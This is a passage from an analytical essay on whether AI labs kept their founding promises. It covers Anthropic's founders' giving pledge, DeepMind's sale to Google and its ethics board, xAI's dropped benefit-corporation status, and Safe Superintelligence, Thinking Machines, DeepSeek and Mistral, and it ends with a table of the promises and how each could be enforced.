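Anthropic's candour towards its own staff has drawn criticism too. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic says that the company put secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI was criticised for a similar practice. The critic also says that a co-founder's public account of those clauses was false, and cites former employees. These are one side's claims, but they deserve the same weight as similar complaints about OpenAI. They count against Anthropic's openness but are weak evidence of why its founders started the company.

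### The founders' shares and their pledge to give

Before the listing, each of Anthropic's founders held about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They had never promised to go without equity, but they can't point to a sacrifice like the one OpenAI's founders made in 2015.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If that applied to their whole stakes at the offer price, they would give away about $110 billion in total and keep about $4 billion each. With that much left, money could still be a motive, but founders interested mainly in money would be unlikely to make such a pledge and then honor it.

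As with OpenAI's $1 billion, a pledge isn't money received. Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express. They are worth about $380 million, or just under 2% of his total holding. If he donated them, as seems likely, he has begun to give but still has far more to give. He could hardly have given much more in cash while the company was private, but the listing removes that excuse.

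The founders won't lose control by giving away shares, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% however little of the company they own. The pledge is therefore evidence about how much they want money, but not about how much they want power, which was the more divisive issue among OpenAI's founders.

Each founder also registered to sell 3,378,378 shares in the listing, worth about $280 million, or 1.4% of what each held. People with nearly all their wealth in one company often sell a little when they can, and the founders may use the proceeds for donations. Large sales would have been stronger evidence of what the founders believed, since founders who expected Anthropic to transform the economy would have little reason to sell early.

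Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu. If that means 5% of the whole company, the stake is worth over $70 billion, though it is a much smaller percentage than the roughly 22% of OpenAI that the OpenAI Foundation owns.

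## Mission promises at DeepMind, xAI and newer labs

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual legal forms and later loosened some of their promises. Legal form may matter less than their founders claimed, or a different form might have protected those promises better. Other labs tried some of the alternatives. DeepMind's founders sold an ordinary company and relied on promises from the buyer. Musk registered xAI as a benefit corporation but gave up that status about a year later.

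There are too few labs for a statistical test. But if a lab's legal form determined what happened to its mission, we would expect labs with stricter forms to have kept more of their promises.

### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Thiel's Founders Fund and a trust led by Musk were small investors, according to City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. Jaan Tallinn also invested.

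Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and confirmed the purchase but not the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP report, cites estimates of $400 million to $500 million. City AM gave a price of £400 million, then worth about $660 million. Lessonist's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2025), a reader's summary of Olson's book about DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a similar figure of $650 million, so the higher estimates are probably right.

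According to the same summary, DeepMind could afford good researchers but not the computing power they needed. OpenAI's founders made much the same argument three years later. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, though with difficulty. Nobody had done this in 2014, so DeepMind's founders had better grounds for thinking they had to sell.

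Lessonist also says that DeepMind turned down a higher offer from Facebook and that Google accepted two conditions, that nobody would use DeepMind's work for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee its AI. If this is right, the founders gave up money, which is better evidence of sincerity than a mission statement. But they may also have preferred Google's machines and researchers, so we can't tell how much of that money they gave up for the conditions.

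### The ethics board

Three years after Google bought DeepMind, the Guardian was still asking *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported that the board had first met in early 2016, but that its members and the subjects they discussed remained secret. In October 2017 DeepMind launched a research unit on ethics and society, separate from the board.

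*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five things a company has to decide: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions (and whether they are binding) and its resources. Google and DeepMind didn't make any of these public when they set up their own board. The paper also warns that an ethics board usually can't force a company's directors to do anything.

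Boards that operate in public can fail too. Google shut down an external AI advisory council a week after announcing it because people objected to some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations at least embarrassed Axon, whereas the public would probably never have known if someone had resigned from DeepMind's board in protest.

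DeepMind reviewed some of its work internally. Schuett and colleagues report that its Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. A committee of insiders can improve decisions the company wants to get right, but it is a poor safeguard when the parent company is determined to go ahead.

### Enforcing a buyer's promise

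A buyer's promise can be legally binding after a sale only if the contract includes it and somebody has both the right and a reason to sue. The terms of DeepMind's sale are unpublished, so we don't know whether its conditions met this test.

Even with a clear clause, the sellers would have had trouble enforcing it. English courts normally award compensation for financial loss, but the sellers had already been paid and lost nothing measurable when the board met in secret. A court can order a company to keep its promise, but judges are reluctant to give orders they would have to keep supervising, such as an order to run an ethics board properly for years. Members of the public could sue only if the contract gave them that right. DeepMind was unlikely to sue because Google owned it and employed its founders.

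Founders can negotiate better contracts when they sell. Ben & Jerry's kept its independent board when Unilever bought it, and that board sued Unilever in 2022. DeepMind's founders could have asked for a similar board, or for the right to buy the company back if Google broke its word. Founders have the most bargaining power just before they sign, so any protection they leave out of the contract will be hard to obtain later.

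### The attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders seem to have realised this, because they tried to renegotiate. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Suleyman got Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree (reported in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, 2026).

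DeepMind's founders considered a legal structure that nonprofits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. This account comes from a May 2021 Wall Street Journal article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). In April, Hassabis had told staff on a video call that the autonomy talks with Google were over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how people used it. Although such a board could protect Google from a reckless DeepMind project, it couldn't stop Google from overriding the lab's mission.

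Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and could refuse to let it become independent. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £470 million for 2018. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted less than two years. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed other investors, and probably Google's computers as well.

The long negotiations for independence are fairly good evidence that the founders wanted more than a successful sale. They already had Google's money and could have run a well-funded laboratory without becoming independent. But independence would also have given them power, so the negotiations don't show whether they were motivated by concern for humanity or a wish to be in charge. Mallaby told Axios that Hassabis' critics see him as "messianic" and think his desire to win the race distorts DeepMind's mission.

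Olson, who wrote the Journal's report, treats the founders as sincere at the start. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, she calls Hassabis and Altman "two utopian dreamers". As her title suggests, she thinks the AI boom they started went wrong later. On this view, DeepMind's founders tried to keep it from drifting from its mission, and failed.

### Weapons and the merger with Google

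In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research group, to catch up with competitors (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). The merger made any separate promise about DeepMind's work harder to apply, because the combined group built Google's commercial models.

The ban on military use formally lasted longer than the independence talks. In 2018, after employees protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

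More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking the company to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he spent months asking respected people to help hold DeepMind to its existing commitment on autonomous weapons, and that nearly all declined. His experience suggests that an unenforceable promise depends on enough influential people being willing to take risks to defend it.

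Some of the London staff tried to gain more leverage by forming a union. Nolan reports that Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. Even if the union won legal recognition, Google would normally have to bargain with it only over pay, hours and holidays, not over military customers.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that they saw this as a loss of independence. Google disputed that power was moving to California. It said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy, but this promise, like earlier ones, can be enforced only by Google.

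### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, so its legal form included a public purpose, unlike DeepMind's. It committed to creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada law also required an annual outside assessment and a published report on its impact, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Despite that headline, OpenAI didn't adopt the form until 2025.

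xAI ended its benefit status on 9 May 2024, ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI. It did so quietly, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, and CNBC reported the change only in 2025, after a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found the records. In May 2025 Musk's own lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in a court filing against OpenAI, according to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion. If he really didn't know, the status can't have had much influence on how Musk ran the company.

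The advocacy group accused xAI of using its benefit corporation status for publicity. The accusation has some support, since xAI apparently never published an impact report, but it held the status for little more than a year and so can have missed only one or two reports. It also doesn't seem to have advertised the status much. The public learned of it from Peterson's exclusive, *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. A founder who wanted the status mainly for publicity would probably have announced it himself.

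xAI announced a $6 billion funding round later in May 2024, so new investors may have wanted the change. Nobody has published evidence that they asked for it, and xAI hasn't explained its decision.

Even if xAI had kept the status, later mergers would have made it largely irrelevant. xAI merged with X, Musk's social media company, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. The right to enforce xAI's purpose would then have passed to SpaceX, which had little reason to use it. SpaceX went public in June 2026, but Musk kept a majority of the votes.

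### Musk's objections to OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission to develop AI "for the benefit of humanity broadly", as quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said they couldn't "sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI had negotiated with the attorneys general for months and made concessions, while xAI had given up its own public purpose without needing any official's approval.

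Musk can reply that the two cases are legally different. OpenAI accepted charitable donations, including his, whereas xAI took money from investors who expected a profit and knew that its shareholders could change its legal form. It is consistent to believe that a charity must keep its purpose but a company need not.

That reply defends his legal claim, but not his broader warnings. Musk has often said he fears that a big corporation will control AI, which the LessWrong reviewer finds strange now that xAI is part of a trillion-dollar conglomerate. The reviewer wonders whether the fear was mainly about Google, whose co-founder Larry Page thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Or Musk may object much less to concentrated control when he has it, which would fit his demand for initial control of OpenAI in 2017.

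### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) made an unusually specific promise. When Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy launched it in June 2024, they said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. SSI is a for-profit company, and no outside body can hold it to this plan.

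SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia's investment in July 2026 helped bring the total to about $7 billion. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. SSI has never said who holds the votes, so outsiders can't tell whether investors could force him to sell a product.

SSI had kept its promise as of July 2026, since it had nothing on the market. This is weak evidence of commitment, because SSI may not have had anything worth selling. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something earlier than planned, partly because the public should see what powerful AI can do. That could be a good reason, but an early release would also please investors hoping for revenue. The promise won't be properly tested until SSI has a product that customers want and Sutskever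 still thinks it should wait.

Thinking Machines Lab made a vaguer promise. In February 2025 Mira Murati and her colleagues said they wanted to make AI easier to understand and adapt, and that they would often publish research and code. They registered the company as a public benefit corporation and raised $2 billion that summer at a $12 billion valuation.

According to press reports at the time, Murati's vote on her company's board counts for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. She had seen OpenAI's directors dismiss Altman and fail to keep him out. Her voting power lets her protect the mission from investors if she believes in it, but the other directors can't stop her if she abandons it.

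Murati's voting power also couldn't stop co-founders from leaving. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The company needs billions of dollars more from investors and may have to negotiate over Murati's powers to get it, although there are no reports that investors have asked her to give them up.

### DeepSeek and Mistral

DeepSeek and Mistral are useful comparisons because neither has claimed to be a nonprofit. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using algorithms, created DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it. Liang Wenfeng founded both the fund and the lab. Three former researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris the same year with €105 million, mostly from venture capital firms. In 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder.

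Both labs have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of important models, so anyone can run and modify them. This is closer to the openness OpenAI's founders described in 2015 than most of OpenAI's own releases have been. A newcomer has commercial reasons to do this, since free models attract developers who would otherwise use a better-known lab's products. In 2024, once it had customers for them, Mistral started keeping some of its best models closed.

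Openness has one advantage over the other promises. Once a lab publishes a model under a permissive licence, people can keep their copies even if the lab's owners change their minds, though the lab can still stop publishing new models.

### The same request to four labs

In 2026 the Pentagon made similar requests of several labs, which allows a rough test of whether a lab's legal form affects its conduct. Google, an ordinary company, agreed to classified military use. So did xAI, by then part of another ordinary company, and OpenAI, a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a board appointed by a charity. Anthropic, also a PBC but without a charity above it, refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contracts weren't identical, but OpenAI didn't take the strictest position even though it had the strongest formal link to a charity.

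Legal form doesn't seem to explain these decisions. The law let all four labs refuse, and the outcome depended on what their leaders were willing to lose. Legal form matters more when leaders want to abandon a promise and someone else can object. The table includes one promise each from OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

| Lab | Promise | Mechanism | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
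| DeepMind | An ethics board would oversee its AI (2014) | Reported condition of the sale to Google | At most the sellers, depending on unpublished terms | The board met in secret; by 2021 the plan was for mostly Google executives to review DeepMind's work |
| DeepMind | No military use of its work (2014) | Reported condition of the sale; also Google's AI principles from 2018 | At most the sellers; nobody outside Google could enforce the principles | Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 and signed a Pentagon deal in 2026 |
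| xAI | A positive impact on society and the environment (2023) | Nevada benefit corporation | Shareholders | xAI gave up the status in May 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | No product before a safe superintelligence (2024) | Public statement | Nobody outside the company | It had no product on the market by July 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that people can understand and adapt, with published research and code (2025) | PBC and public statement | Shareholders could enforce the PBC's duties; nobody could enforce the plan to publish | Too early to judge |
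| Mistral | Open models (2023) | Public statements and permissive licences | Users can keep models already released; nobody can demand new ones | It publishes some models and keeps others closed |
| DeepSeek | Open models (2023) | Public statements and permissive licences | Users can keep models already released; nobody can demand new ones | It was still publishing models in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its assets would serve a charitable purpose (2015) | Charity law | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Nonprofit control survived in a weaker form after they intervened |
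| Anthropic | To pause if its safeguards fell behind (2023) | Company policy | Nobody outside the company | Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 |
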